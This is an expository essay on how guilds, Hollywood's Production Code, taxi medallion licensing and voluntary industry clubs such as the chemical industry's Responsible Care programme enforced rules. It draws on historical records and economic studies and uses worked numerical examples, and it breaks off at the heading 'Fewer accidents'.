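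Guild rules can't have been the whole problem either, because York's garment trades also had guilds and they grew. They admitted 85 new freemen, people with the right to trade in the city, between 1509 and 1518, and 224 between 1594 and 1603. Between the same two periods, new freemen in the textile trades fell from 55 to 28, and only one of those 28 was a woollen weaver. Water power and cheap fuel mattered a great deal for making cloth but presumably much less for sewing it.

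### How guilds responded

York's authorities mostly tightened their rules. In 1551 they forbade coverlet weavers, who made bedcovers, to use more than one loom. In 1568 they confirmed that a stranger had to pay at least 5 marks (£3 6s. 8d.) or serve a seven-year apprenticeship before trading in the city. By the early seventeenth century the weavers had more than 70 by-laws, although very little weaving was left to regulate.

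Guilds also lobbied Parliament. An Act of 1542–3 gave York's guild of coverlet weavers the power to search every fair and market north of the River Trent for coverlets made outside the city. A survey of 1595 found that nobody in Yorkshire outside the city was making them any more. But York produced only two packs of coverlets and carpets a month, at roughly 90 kilograms a pack.

Other guilds went to court. In Antwerp, disputes over compulsory membership were the third most common kind of guild litigation, after disputes over guild privileges and over the boundaries between trades. Guilds also commonly raided outside producers. In the German district of Wildberg, for example, weavers confiscated black-market yarn from village spinners.

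Guilds sometimes relaxed their rules instead. In the 1680s the London weavers accepted new techniques from Huguenots, Protestant refugees from France, on condition that the newcomers joined the guild and employed English weavers. More often governments pushed for looser rules, and they lifted entry requirements when epidemics had killed too many craftsmen. Some Dutch towns forced their guilds to lower entry barriers in the 1750s, and many poorer people, especially women, entered the trades as a result.

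As London's guilds lost control of the city's trades, they increasingly became places to socialise and make business contacts. Membership had become close to voluntary, and of 850 merchants active in the city in the late seventeenth century, only 38 per cent joined a guild.

### Worsted weaving in Württemberg

In the 1560s, country people in Württemberg, a principality in south-west Germany, began weaving worsteds, light woollen cloths for export. Within twenty years, established weavers were collecting money from house to house to lobby for a guild. Ogilvie (2002), in *Guilds, Efficiency, and Social Capital*, reconstructed what happened next from the guild's account books, court minutes and merchants' registers.

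The district of Calw obtained a state guild charter in 1589, and Wildberg followed in 1597. An ordinance of 1611 covered all six main worsted districts. These guilds included villages as well as towns, so rural weavers could not legally work outside them. In 1650 the state also gave 22 merchants and dyers in Calw the sole right to dye and export worsteds. The weavers had to sell to them, at prices and in quantities that the two sides negotiated under state supervision.

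The Wildberg weavers' guild employed loom inspectors and sometimes spies to watch its members. About every seven months, it held an assembly where each master had to report any offences he knew of. Between 1598 and 1760, the guild fined 653 people for 85 kinds of offence. The fines ranged from two to nine days' earnings, and a weaver who sold to an unauthorised trader also lost the cloth.

State support required constant lobbying, which took more than a quarter of the Wildberg guild's revenue. The annual expense equaled 115 days of one weaver's earnings, or less than a day's pay for each of the 150 to 250 masters, although members also gave their time. In 1689 a sixth of them marched to Stuttgart to plead with the prince. The Calw merchants lent the state large sums, and in 1736 the state extended their privileges, partly because they had helped to raise money during a threatened French invasion.

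Württemberg's worsted industry supported 30 to 40 per cent of the people in the main weaving communities for two and a half centuries. The merchants' association lasted until exports collapsed in the late 1790s, and the weavers' guilds lasted until the state abolished all guilds in 1864. But Württemberg's worsteds compared poorly with those from Thuringia, France, the Netherlands and England, where guilds in the trade were weak or absent. Foreigners were free to buy those worsteds instead, even though the state could jail or fine villagers who competed with the guild.

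### Competition or the law

Country people in both Yorkshire and Württemberg could weave cheap cloth for export. In Yorkshire they competed with the city, while in Württemberg the state put them under the guild's control. The contrast suggests that guilds could survive cheap rural labour as long as their legal powers extended to the countryside. But the two regions differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove it.

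York's coverlet Act is a better test because it changed the law for one trade in one city. York's woollen weavers had an old right, on paper, to make cloth for the whole county, but evidently nobody enforced it against Halifax or Leeds, and the West Riding flourished. Once the coverlet weavers had real powers of search, their rivals in the county disappeared. But enforcement did not reduce the high costs that had made York uncompetitive, and the city's own coverlet trade did not recover.

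Where guilds lost their powers, outsiders were ready to compete. In Brno, in what is now the Czech Republic, the woollen industry grew rapidly in the 1760s as soon as the weavers' guilds lost control of entry and technology. After the German city of Aachen abolished its guilds in the early nineteenth century, textile production expanded in the surrounding countryside and factories opened in neighbouring towns. Other reforms and events may have contributed to the growth in both places.

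Competition and law also affected each other. Ogilvie argues that guilds lost official support first in England and the Low Countries because towns there competed and limited each other's privileges, parliaments restrained rulers from granting favours, and governments found better ways to tax and borrow. Wealthy people who wanted to enter guild trades also objected to the guilds' monopolies. Rural industry was creating more such people, so competition probably helped weaken the legal barriers against competition itself.

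Epstein went further and argued that guilds never really failed, because governments always abolished them by force. This fits France in 1791 and Germany in the 1860s. It is much less convincing for England, where Parliament did not act until 1835. Ogilvie reports that only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600. The Crown had confiscated some of their property during the Reformation, but there had been no general abolition.

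### Did guild rules protect quality and skill?

Epstein's main defence of guilds concerns training. A master spends time and food on a new apprentice, who also wastes materials. The master recovers this later by paying the trained apprentice less than the market wage. But a rival who has spent nothing on training can offer more and hire the apprentice away. Masters who expect this will train fewer people. A master can also use apprentices as cheap labour and dismiss them before teaching them the trade.

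A guild can punish both kinds of cheating if every master has to belong to it. Compulsory membership may therefore have made training worthwhile, even though it looks like a device for keeping competitors out. If so, a producer outside the guild who hires workers trained by others is a free rider, and he makes training less worthwhile as well as pushing down prices.

Epstein noted that the earliest records of craft guilds always concern apprenticeship contracts. In late eighteenth-century England, as guilds lost influence, more apprentices left before finishing. Rural industry seemed to borrow new techniques from towns and contribute few of its own. When Dutch shipbuilding moved from the towns to the rural Zaan district after 1600, for example, innovation fell sharply.

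None of this is decisive. A guild that mainly wanted to limit entry would also have apprenticeship contracts in its records. Epstein himself thought apprentices were leaving partly because demand for semi-skilled workers was growing and travel had become easier.

Ogilvie's evidence comes mostly from how guilds treated apprentices. In 1582 established weavers in Württemberg complained that peasants and women were learning to make worsteds in a few weeks or months and selling them successfully abroad. The guild later required a full apprenticeship, but it certified every worsted apprentice who served his time, without an examination. Masters' widows, who had no guild training, made up about 17 per cent of working weavers. In mid-eighteenth-century Paris, fewer than half of new master goldsmiths had qualified through an ordinary apprenticeship, and among the ribbon makers of Rouen fewer than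 a tenth had.

Ogilvie found the guild's quality controls just as weak. In Wildberg the average fine for a quality offence was 0.36 gulden, compared with 0.59 for other offences. The inspectors checked only the size of the cloth, which any buyer could measure, and masters took turns at the job so that each could collect the fees. Merchants ended up doing their own inspections.

Some of the guild's rules even made the cloth worse. The guild capped the price of wool and the pay of spinners, so wool sellers and spinners had little reason to offer anything better. In 1661 inspectors refused to approve the cheap cloth of a weaver called Jacob Zeyher. He protested that his customers wanted it that way. The inspectors complained that his low prices were hurting the craft.

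Epstein seems to have changed his position on quality. In 1998 he thought that town authorities or merchants could guarantee the quality of exports just as well as guilds. Ten years later, according to *Rehabilitating the guilds* (Ogilvie 2008), he was arguing that guild controls were the best way to ensure high and consistent quality. He took the many prosecutions for poor cloth as a sign that the guild cared about quality. Ogilvie thought they showed that the fines were too small to deter anyone.

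Epstein (2008), in *Craft guilds in the pre‐modern economy*, also objected that Württemberg was not typical of European industry and that Ogilvie underestimated the guilds of England and the Low Countries. The concern is reasonable for training, since worsted weaving could be learned quickly, unlike some other crafts. Ogilvie does have an example from a highly skilled trade, English precision instrument making, which led Europe in the eighteenth century partly because London's guilds no longer controlled who could enter. But Epstein believed that English guilds were still the main source of specialised training at the time, so some instrument makers may have learned their skills under guild rules.

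Overall, Ogilvie has the stronger case, especially on quality, because account books and court records are better evidence of what guilds did than statutes are. Epstein's argument also has a gap, because it requires guilds that were too weak to keep competitors out but strong enough to police apprenticeships. Wallis (2005), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe*, agreed with Epstein that cheating by masters and apprentices could be a major problem, but found little evidence that guilds prevented it. *A review essay on The European Guilds*, which discusses Ogilvie's book on the subject, likewise concluded that guilds mainly benefited their members at other people's expense.

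### After abolition

When France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of men and women applied to enter trades that had been closed to them. The growth of textile production around Brno and Aachen suggests new producers found customers. But growth in entry and output doesn't show whether the average piece of cloth got better or worse.

Industries that never had guilds provide better evidence about quality. In the eighteenth century the West Riding had the most successful worsted industry in Europe, selling cloth that was often cheap and crude. Merchants and customers inspected it when they bought it. But lace makers in Venice and linen weavers in northern Bohemia were known for fine work without guild supervision. Producers outside guilds could evidently make crude or fine goods if people would pay for them, so ending a guild's minimum standard probably widened the range of goods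 on sale, which helped poorer customers most.

Less is known about training. Apprenticeship did not depend entirely on guilds, because in many trades families and masters made private agreements that they could enforce like any other contract. In England the number of apprentices was still rising in the late eighteenth century, though fewer of them completed their terms. After guilds were abolished, according to Epstein, unions, professional associations and public bodies took over training. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically studied what replaced guilds where they lacked political backing.

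## Rules enforced through a bottleneck: film censorship and taxi licences

Guilds could bind non-members because town officials and courts would punish those who broke guild rules. A private group without that backing can sometimes do the same if its members control a bottleneck, a facility or channel that every seller needs, and refuse to carry any product that breaks their rule. An outsider may lawfully sell elsewhere but will still obey if there are too few customers there.

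Suppose a film that follows the rule would earn $1 million, 60 per cent of it from cinemas the members control. If the film breaks the rule, those cinemas will not show it, but its notoriety raises its takings in other cinemas by half. It then earns only $600,000, so its maker obeys. If the members control only 30 per cent of the market, the same film earns $1.05 million by breaking the rule. In general, if breaking the rule raises takings by a proportion g wherever the film can still play, the rule holds only while the members control more than g/(1 + g) of the market. With a gain of 50 per cent, the threshold is a third. The rule can therefore weaken because films gain another way to reach customers, or because customers become keener on what the rule forbids.

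Hollywood's Production Code was a private rule that film companies adopted and enforced themselves, through a bottleneck, for about twenty years. Taxi licensing is a public rule that cities enforce by law, but it also relies on a bottleneck, because it controls who may pick up passengers in the street.

### The seal and the cinemas

Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, and Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher of film trade papers, drafted the Code, and the major studios adopted it through their trade association in 1930. It prohibited films that would lower the moral standards of their audience or create sympathy for crime or sin, and set detailed rules on matters such as costume, dancing and religion.

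For four years the studios often ignored the Production Code. Koppes (2012), in *Show Stoppers*, says weekly cinema admissions fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and sex was an obvious way to fill the seats. Each studio gained from making daring films, even though the studios together risked boycotts and federal censorship. Koppes sees this as the usual problem of a cartel whose members undercut each other. A studio that disliked a ruling could appeal to a jury of other producers, who usually sided with it because they might need the same favour later.

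A Catholic boycott in 1934 frightened the studios into enforcing their code seriously. *Hollywood's Censor* (Doherty, 2007) describes how the association set up a Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, a Catholic former journalist. His staff checked scripts before filming and finished films before release, and gave a seal to those that passed. A company that released a film without the seal faced a $25,000 fine. Appeals now went to the association's board in New York.

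The fine mattered less than the big studios' ownership of cinemas. Five companies (Paramount, Warner Bros., Twentieth Century-Fox, RKO and MGM's parent, Loew's) made and distributed films and owned cinemas. In 1945 they had interests in only about 17 per cent of American cinemas, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc* (1948). But in the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, they were affiliated with at least 70 per cent of the first-run cinemas, which showed new films first and charged the most. Thirty-eight of those cities had no independent first-run cinema.

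Koppes estimates that the studios' chains produced between 50 and 80 per cent of cinema revenue. To make up for losing those chains, a film without a seal would have had to double its takings everywhere else if their share was 50 per cent, or take five times as much if it was 80 per cent.

The studios also had power over cinemas they didn't own. Under block booking, an independent cinema had to take a studio's films as a package, and a cinema that showed films without a seal risked losing its supply from all the majors. New York's dressmakers had made a similar threat against shops that stocked copied designs. Columbia, Universal and United Artists owned no cinemas, but *The American Film Industry in the Early 1950s* notes that they also benefited from the system, because they could count on a profitable release for their films.

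By 1938 the association estimated that 98 per cent of films on American screens had the seal. The rest were mostly cheap productions, such as *Sex Madness*, that played in disreputable cinemas. But the Code also shut out more serious outsiders. In 1940 the producer William Nigh tried to get a seal for *No Greater Sin*, a sober drama about venereal disease. Breen negotiated politely and at length, but Nigh failed to get the seal because the Code banned the subject.

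Pete Harrison, who published a newsletter for independent cinema owners, complained in 1946 that Breen was stricter with independent producers than with the majors. Breen angrily denied it. Either way, the seal helped the majors by keeping rival films out of good cinemas, so the Code's moral purpose is hard to separate from its commercial one.

### Other ways to an audience

The Justice Department had been pursuing the studios since 1938 over price fixing and their control of the best cinemas. In May 1948 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against block booking and told the lower court to reconsider whether the five majors should have to sell their cinemas. The majors later agreed to sell them as part of settlements with the government. Paramount split off its cinemas at the end of 1949, but *Economic Effects of Vertical Disintegration* (Silver, 2010) reports that the whole process took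 until 1957 because demand for cinemas was low and the studios struggled to get reasonable prices.

The new owners had never promised to respect the seal, but most exhibitors still refused unsealed films because they feared local censors and needed films from the majors. One exhibitor complained in 1953 that the majors seemed to lose interest in supplying cinemas that had booked foreign films and other "mavericks".

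Foreign films were the first to get round the Code in respectable cinemas. They played in art houses, which were small cinemas that specialised in them, and some of the films had no seal. By Koppes's count, foreign films rose from 19 per cent of the major companies' features shown in the United States in 1946 to 43 per cent in 1956.

One of these imports, *The Miracle*, led to a change in the law. The Italian film is about a peasant woman who thinks that Saint Joseph has made her pregnant. Joseph Burstyn, a small distributor, didn't apply for a seal for it. New York's state censors approved the film, but the state withdrew its licence after Catholic leaders protested. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in Burstyn's favour, holding that the constitutional guarantee of free speech covers films and that a state can't ban one for being sacrilegious.

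The ruling restricted governments but not the Code, since it didn't oblige private companies to show anything. But it helped unsealed films indirectly, because cinema owners had less to fear from local censors. It also removed part of the reason for the Code, which was to prevent government censorship. *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of the subject in the 1950s, reports that seven states and several dozen local authorities had censorship boards early in the decade. By 1965 only four state boards and ten local ones were still active.

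In 1953 the director Otto Preminger made *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy whose characters talk a lot about seduction and virginity but do nothing immoral. Breen refused it a seal because of its "unacceptably light attitude" to these subjects, and the association's board backed him. United Artists temporarily left the association to avoid the fine and released the film anyway.

By early December it had played in more than 3,300 cinemas in the United States and Canada and taken over $8.5 million at the box office, according to the film's own advertisement in Motion Picture Daily (1953). Cinemas keep much of that money, and United Artists, the distributor, expected to receive about $4 million, according to Harrison's Reports (1954). Doherty cites trade sources who thought the figure would have been only $1.2 million without the controversy. If they were roughly right, defying the Code more than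 tripled the film's earnings, even though many cinemas refused to show it. The fine would have cost United Artists less than 1 per cent of its receipts.

United Artists had always been a junior member of the association and owned no cinemas. The next company to defy the Code was RKO, one of the five majors. It released *The French Line*, a 3-D musical starring Jane Russell, without a seal. The association imposed the fine and RKO refused to pay. But more than a year later, RKO's owner, Howard Hughes, agreed to the cuts that Breen's office wanted in order to get the seal, so the seal must still have had some value.

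### From a code to ratings

The members responded by loosening their rule. In January 1954 Harrison's Reports printed a letter in which Samuel Goldwyn, a veteran producer who had helped start the Code, warned that more people would bypass it unless the association brought it up to date. That September the association lifted its ban on interracial romance and allowed characters to say "hell" and "damn" in moderation. In 1955 Preminger and United Artists released another film without a seal, *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict. The following year the association ended its outright bans on stories about drugs, abortion and kidnapping.

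A much more permissive code followed in 1966, and on 1 November 1968 the association replaced it with age ratings. With ratings, the association warns parents about a film's content instead of telling producers what they may show. The ratings still depend partly on cinemas. Doherty wrote in 2007 that the multiplexes, which had most of the country's screens, would not book a film with the adults-only rating.

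It is hard to say how much the loss of the cinemas contributed to this. Television, suburban life, changing taste and foreign competition all affected the film business in the same years, and Silver warns that this limits what statistics can show. EBSCO's *Hollywood Studio System Is Transformed* calls the 1948 decision "almost irrelevant", because shrinking audiences were already forcing an end to the large cinema chains. By the mid-1950s weekly attendance had fallen by half.

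Television gave the studios a reason to change, and it was also an outsider with a looser rule. The broadcasters' code allowed stories about kidnapping and drug addiction, which the film Code banned. In 1955 MGM bought a kidnapping story that ABC had already broadcast, and the association's board overruled its own censors so that MGM could film it. But falling attendance doesn't fully explain the change, because in 1951, with television already spreading, the association mostly tightened the Code, adding an explicit ban on abortion as a subject and restoring an absolute ban on drug stories.

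The general loosening came after *The Moon Is Blue* made money, which suggests that the film's success mattered. The timing isn't conclusive, because the association had informally considered the 1954 changes a year earlier and held them back to avoid appearing to give in.

Free-speech law can't be the whole explanation either, since the 1952 ruling didn't apply to private rules and the Code survived in some form for another sixteen years. Changing taste probably mattered more. Audiences laughed at *The Moon Is Blue*, and small towns showed little sign of outrage. But people had also paid to see racy films in the early 1930s, before the seal had any force, and the studios stopped making them when enforcement began. Some of the demand Preminger met in 1953 was therefore old, but by then a producer no longer needed Breen's approval to reach enough customers.

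Cinemas also had other reasons to turn a film down. *Baby Doll* received a seal in 1956, but Catholic groups threatened to boycott cinemas that showed it, and its director, Elia Kazan, later admitted that it never made a profit. After the association lifted the ban on interracial romance, studios waited more than a decade to make full use of their freedom because they feared a boycott by southern cinema owners. Local pressure may therefore still keep an outsider from some customers after it escapes one bottleneck.

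### Taxi medallions and the smartphone

New York has limited the number of its taxis since 1937. Each yellow cab must have a medallion, a transferable licence in the form of a metal plate on the bonnet. By the mid-2010s there were about 13,600 medallions. In the busiest parts of the city, only yellow cabs could legally pick up passengers who hailed them in the street. Other licensed cars could only take passengers who had booked.

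Smartphones made booking a car almost as quick as hailing one. When Uber started in New York in 2011, it used cars and drivers licensed under the city's existing rules for booked cars, which didn't cap the number of cars. Elsewhere the rules had to change. California, for example, created a new legal category for app-based rides in 2013. New York's yellow cabs kept their exclusive right to pick up passengers who hailed them on the street, but passengers had less need to hail a cab.

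Medallions rose from about $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, according to a New York Times investigation published in 2019. By 2018 many were selling for less than $200,000. The city's trip records show that yellow cabs made about 165 million trips in 2014 and about 84 million in 2019, a loss of roughly 220,000 trips a day. By then the apps were providing more than 700,000 trips a day, so most of their trips did not replace ones that yellow cabs had been making in 2014.

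The apps did less damage than the collapse in medallion prices suggests. The Times found that drivers' incomes had barely grown during the boom, and that lenders had driven up prices by making reckless loans to buyers who couldn't afford them. Part of the million-dollar price was a bubble that might have burst even without the apps. But a medallion was valuable because it limited competition, so its price would surely have fallen a long way once taxis had lost half their trips.

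Drivers who worked for taxi companies lost much less than those who had borrowed to buy a medallion, many of whom went bankrupt. In *Drivers of disruption?*, Berger, Chen and Frey (2018) compared American cities that Uber reached at different times. After Uber arrived, waged taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 per cent relative to those in cities it had not yet reached, but the number of drivers didn't fall noticeably. Driving for an app didn't pay very well either. In a 2018 study for New York City, the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich estimated that a minimum of $17.22 an hour after expenses would raise pay for 85 per cent of app drivers.

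### Why license drivers at all?

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, Leland (1979) explained how a licence can help buyers even though it reduces their choice. In his model, buyers can't judge a seller's quality beforehand, so they will pay only what an average seller is worth. This price is too low for the best sellers, whose costs are higher, so they leave. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more good sellers leave.

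Suppose drivers' costs range evenly from $0 to $30 a trip, better drivers have higher costs, and every trip is worth one and a half times its cost to the passenger. If all the drivers work, the average trip costs $15 to provide and is worth $22.50. Passengers won't pay more than that, so drivers whose costs are higher stop working. The average trip is now worth only about $17, so more drivers stop, and this continues until none are left.

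Now suppose a licence excludes drivers whose costs are below $10. The average trip then costs $20 and is worth $30, which is just enough to keep the best drivers. Two-thirds of the drivers work, and the market survives.

Leland also considered what would happen if a profession set its own standard. In the same example, raising the minimum from $10 to $18 makes the average trip worth $36 and cost $24. The remaining drivers earn an average of $12 a trip instead of $10, so they would like the change. But only 40 per cent of the original drivers can now work, and the total gain from all trips falls by 28 per cent. Leland thought a profession might set its standard too low, but was more likely to set it too high.

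His argument supports driver tests, vehicle inspections and insurance, but not a fixed number of medallions, which keeps out good drivers as well as bad ones. The apps mainly avoided this cap, since their drivers in New York still needed a city licence.

### Ratings and tracking

Apps reduce the ignorance that Leland's argument starts from. Passengers can see a driver's rating and follow the route on a map, and the company can drop poorly rated drivers. A passenger who hails a cab in the street usually knows nothing about the driver and will probably never meet him again, so there is little to stop him from taking a longer route.

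Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2021), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, compared taxi and Uber trips in New York that had the same start, destination and time. On airport trips with a metered fare, taxi drivers took routes that were 8 per cent longer on average than Uber drivers' routes, and the gap was wider for passengers from out of town. The gap disappeared on airport trips with a flat fare, where a detour earns the driver nothing. This is strong evidence that taxi drivers took detours to raise the fare, because a difference in skill or navigation equipment should have lengthened the flat-fare trips too.

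Competition may also have improved the taxis. Wallsten (2015), in *The Competitive Effects of the Sharing Economy*, found that as Uber grew, complaints per taxi trip fell in New York, and Chicago passengers complained less about problems such as rude drivers and broken card machines. He measured Uber's growth by how often people searched for it on Google and tried to allow for other trends. The complaints are weaker evidence than the matched trips, because dissatisfied passengers may have switched to Uber and stopped complaining about taxis.

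*Service Quality on Online Platforms* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) used data from drivers' phones to measure driving behaviour such as speeding and hard braking. On comparable trips, ordinary Uber drivers drove better than professional taxi drivers who also took trips through the app. Drivers improved after a warning about low ratings, and in a randomised experiment they also improved when Uber told them how they had been driving.

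Deaths and assaults are too rare for an individual driver's ratings to reveal much about them. Studies of road deaths have also reached different results. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, in *The Cost of Convenience*, compared American cities before and after ride services arrived and found about 3 per cent more fatal accidents, perhaps because there was more traffic. Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, used Uber's own records of trips in each neighbourhood, a better measure of how much people used the service, and estimated that it reduced traffic deaths by 4 per cent. Neither study shows whether a passenger is safer with an app driver than in a taxi.

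Uber received nearly 6,000 reports of serious sexual assault in 2017 and 2018, over about 2.3 billion trips, according to its first American safety report. No comparable national count exists for taxis. Ratings and tracking seem to be a good substitute for a licence in regulating routes and manners, but there isn't enough evidence to say the same about serious crime. New York's experience doesn't provide that evidence, because the city kept its background checks for app drivers.

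### Looser rules or rules for the newcomers

The film studios and the taxi owners wanted different things from their rules, partly because the studios' rule was private and the taxi owners' was public. The studios could change the Code by a vote of their own board. They had little prospect of a law that would bind outsiders to it. The Baltimore judge who overturned Maryland's ban on *The Moon Is Blue* said, "If the Production Code were law, it would be plainly unconstitutional." The studios had also adopted the Code to avoid government control.

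Taxi owners couldn't vote to change the medallion system, but they could ask the authorities to apply it to the apps. In New York, lenders with a financial stake in medallions argued that a booking through an app was really a street hail, and a judge rejected this in 2015. Chicago's taxi owners argued that the city had in effect taken their property by letting in competitors under lighter rules. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2016. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a taxi permit gives its owner the right to operate a taxi, but not to be free of competition.

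The owners eventually did better in politics. New York's mayor proposed limiting the growth of app-based services in 2015 but backed down after Uber campaigned against him. In August 2018 the city council froze most new licences for app cars for a year and authorised minimum pay for their drivers, which took effect in early 2019. By then the city had roughly 80,000 app cars, about six times the number of yellow cabs, so the freeze came too late to restore the medallion's value. The freeze also protected already licensed app drivers from new competitors.

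When Toronto legalised Uber in 2016, it dropped its compulsory training course for taxi drivers, so neither taxi nor Uber drivers had to take one. In 2018 a new Uber driver's passenger died in a crash, and the following year the council voted to require training for both groups.

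## Standards that pay through reputation

Hollywood's studios could make outsiders follow the Production Code because they controlled the best cinemas, but most industry associations control nothing that outsiders need. These associations can still make a costly rule worth following if membership brings a club benefit, such as a label that customers trust or fewer visits from government inspectors.

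### How a club differs from a cartel

A club can keep its benefit for members, whereas a cartel can't stop outsiders from getting its higher price. The economist James Buchanan set out the theory in "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965). Economists now call something a club good if a group can withhold it from non-members and one member can use it without leaving less for the others. A golf course roughly fits this definition until it gets crowded.

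Buchanan's clubs exist to provide the shared good, which members fund through fees. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies his idea to voluntary environmental programmes, whose members mostly contribute by polluting less than the law allows. In return they share a reputation. A membership list helps customers, lenders and regulators who want to reward cleaner firms but can't tell which ones they are. A firm could also announce its own standard, but people have less reason to trust it because the firm could drop it more easily than it could an association's.

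The value of membership depends on how many firms belong. Potoski and Prakash compare membership to a language, which is more useful to learn if more people speak it. A label on many firms' products is also easier to recognise, but if every firm has it, buyers can't use it to identify the better ones. A stricter standard earns more trust but attracts fewer firms. LEED, a certificate for green buildings, deals with this by offering four grades, from certified to platinum.

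Even with a club benefit, a firm may prefer to free ride, because outsiders also gain from cleaner air and the industry's better reputation. A 2010 paper by van 't Veld and Kotchen, also titled *Green Clubs*, formally models both the benefit that only members receive and the one that everyone shares.

### A club of ten or none

A firm has reason to join if its own share of the common gain, plus the club benefit, at least equals the cost of following the rule. Its share is only what the firm itself gets from the improvement its membership adds.

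Suppose an industry has ten identical firms and the rule costs each member 4. Each member's good conduct improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 1 to every firm, including outsiders. With no club benefit, a firm that joins pays 4 and gets back 1, so nobody joins. Yet if all ten joined, each would pay 4 and receive 10, a net gain of 6.

Now suppose members also share a label, and each of them gets 0.5 from it for every firm in the club. In a club of k members, the label is worth 0.5k to each. A firm therefore joins, or stays, if

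1 + 0.5k ≥ 4

which means that k must be at least 6.

| Members | Each member earns | A member that left would earn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0 |

In a club of five, each member would gain 0.5 by leaving. Once one leaves, the label is worth less and the other four have a stronger reason to leave, so the club shrinks until no members remain. In a club of six, members would neither gain nor lose by leaving, but an outsider could raise its earnings from 6 to 6.5 by joining. Each new member makes the label more valuable, so the club grows until all ten firms belong.

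This club is stable with every firm inside, unlike the cartel of ten, which shrank to three. It is hard to start, though, because the first five firms to join would regret it unless more followed. Founders could avoid this problem by asking firms to sign promises that take effect only once six have signed.

Competition from outsiders makes the club harder to start. If losing sales to firms that skip the standard raises the cost of membership from 4 to 5, the club needs eight members instead of six. If the cost rises above 6, even a club of ten breaks up.

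### Joining without complying

Suppose one firm in the club of ten ignores the rule while the other nine comply, and the public can't tell. It saves the cost of 4 and loses only the 1 that complying would have added to its reputation. It earns 14, compared with 11 if it complied and 9 if it left, so the label gives it a good reason to stay in the club but not to follow the rule.

The club can threaten to expel firms that it catches breaking the rules. An expelled firm earns 9 instead of 14, so in this example the club has to catch at least 60 per cent of offenders to make compliance worthwhile. In a club of seven, where the label is worth less, it has to catch about 86 per cent. Potoski and Prakash list three tools against rule-breaking: outside audits, publication of results, and sanctions. All three cost money, and strict ones may drive firms away.

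### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Nash observed that trade associations have mostly imposed environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts in this way.

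The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency planning, plant safety and dealings with customers (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

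The codes listed areas for firms to work on but set no specific targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

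Some scholars thought this might be enough. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where careful companies could share what they knew and put pressure on careless ones. Chief executives whose companies had fallen behind might be embarrassed in front of their peers. Managers might also come to see pollution and safety differently. Other scholars expected companies to join for the good name and change very little.

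### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox tested these predictions with records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. American law requires factories to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals. King and Lenox gave more weight to more dangerous substances, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

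Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that specialised in chemicals joined more often. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But firms also joined more often if they were dirtier than others in their branch, or worked in a dirtier branch. Some may have wanted to look responsible without spending the money to be so. Others may have joined to learn from cleaner companies, so membership alone doesn't reveal their motives.

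Members' later performance is better evidence. From 1990 to 1996, their emissions relative to those of similar facilities improved more slowly than outsiders' did. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly improvement across all firms. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. But few firms joined or left during those years, so this method had few changes in membership to compare.

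A second test used total emissions to compare the industry before and after 1990. After the programme began, outsiders reduced their emissions faster, by 11 to 19 percentage points a year depending on the model. Members' rate of reduction rose by 7 to 11 points less, a difference that remained significant with fixed effects. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large reductions while improving more slowly than firms outside the programme.

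King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to outsiders. They also offer the more innocent explanation that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than outsiders in 1990. That would have made members look dirtier than they were, and they might have found further cuts harder to make. The models explain very little of the variation between firms, so the finding that members did no better is safer than the finding that they did worse.

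In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. A company joins on behalf of all its plants, so they used conditions at a firm's other plants to estimate the effect of membership on each plant. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, it has more reason to join, and joining also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes.

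In an early version, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution on average. In some calculations, membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent. In 2013, using data from 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this equalled losing roughly four years of progress.

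The method assumes that a company doesn't respond to pressure at one plant by introducing cleaner technology at the others. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, but such tests can't fully confirm it. The size of the increase also varies a lot between the two versions. Still, neither version shows that the programme reduced pollution on average, and King and Lenox didn't find a reduction with different methods either.

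### Fewer accidents

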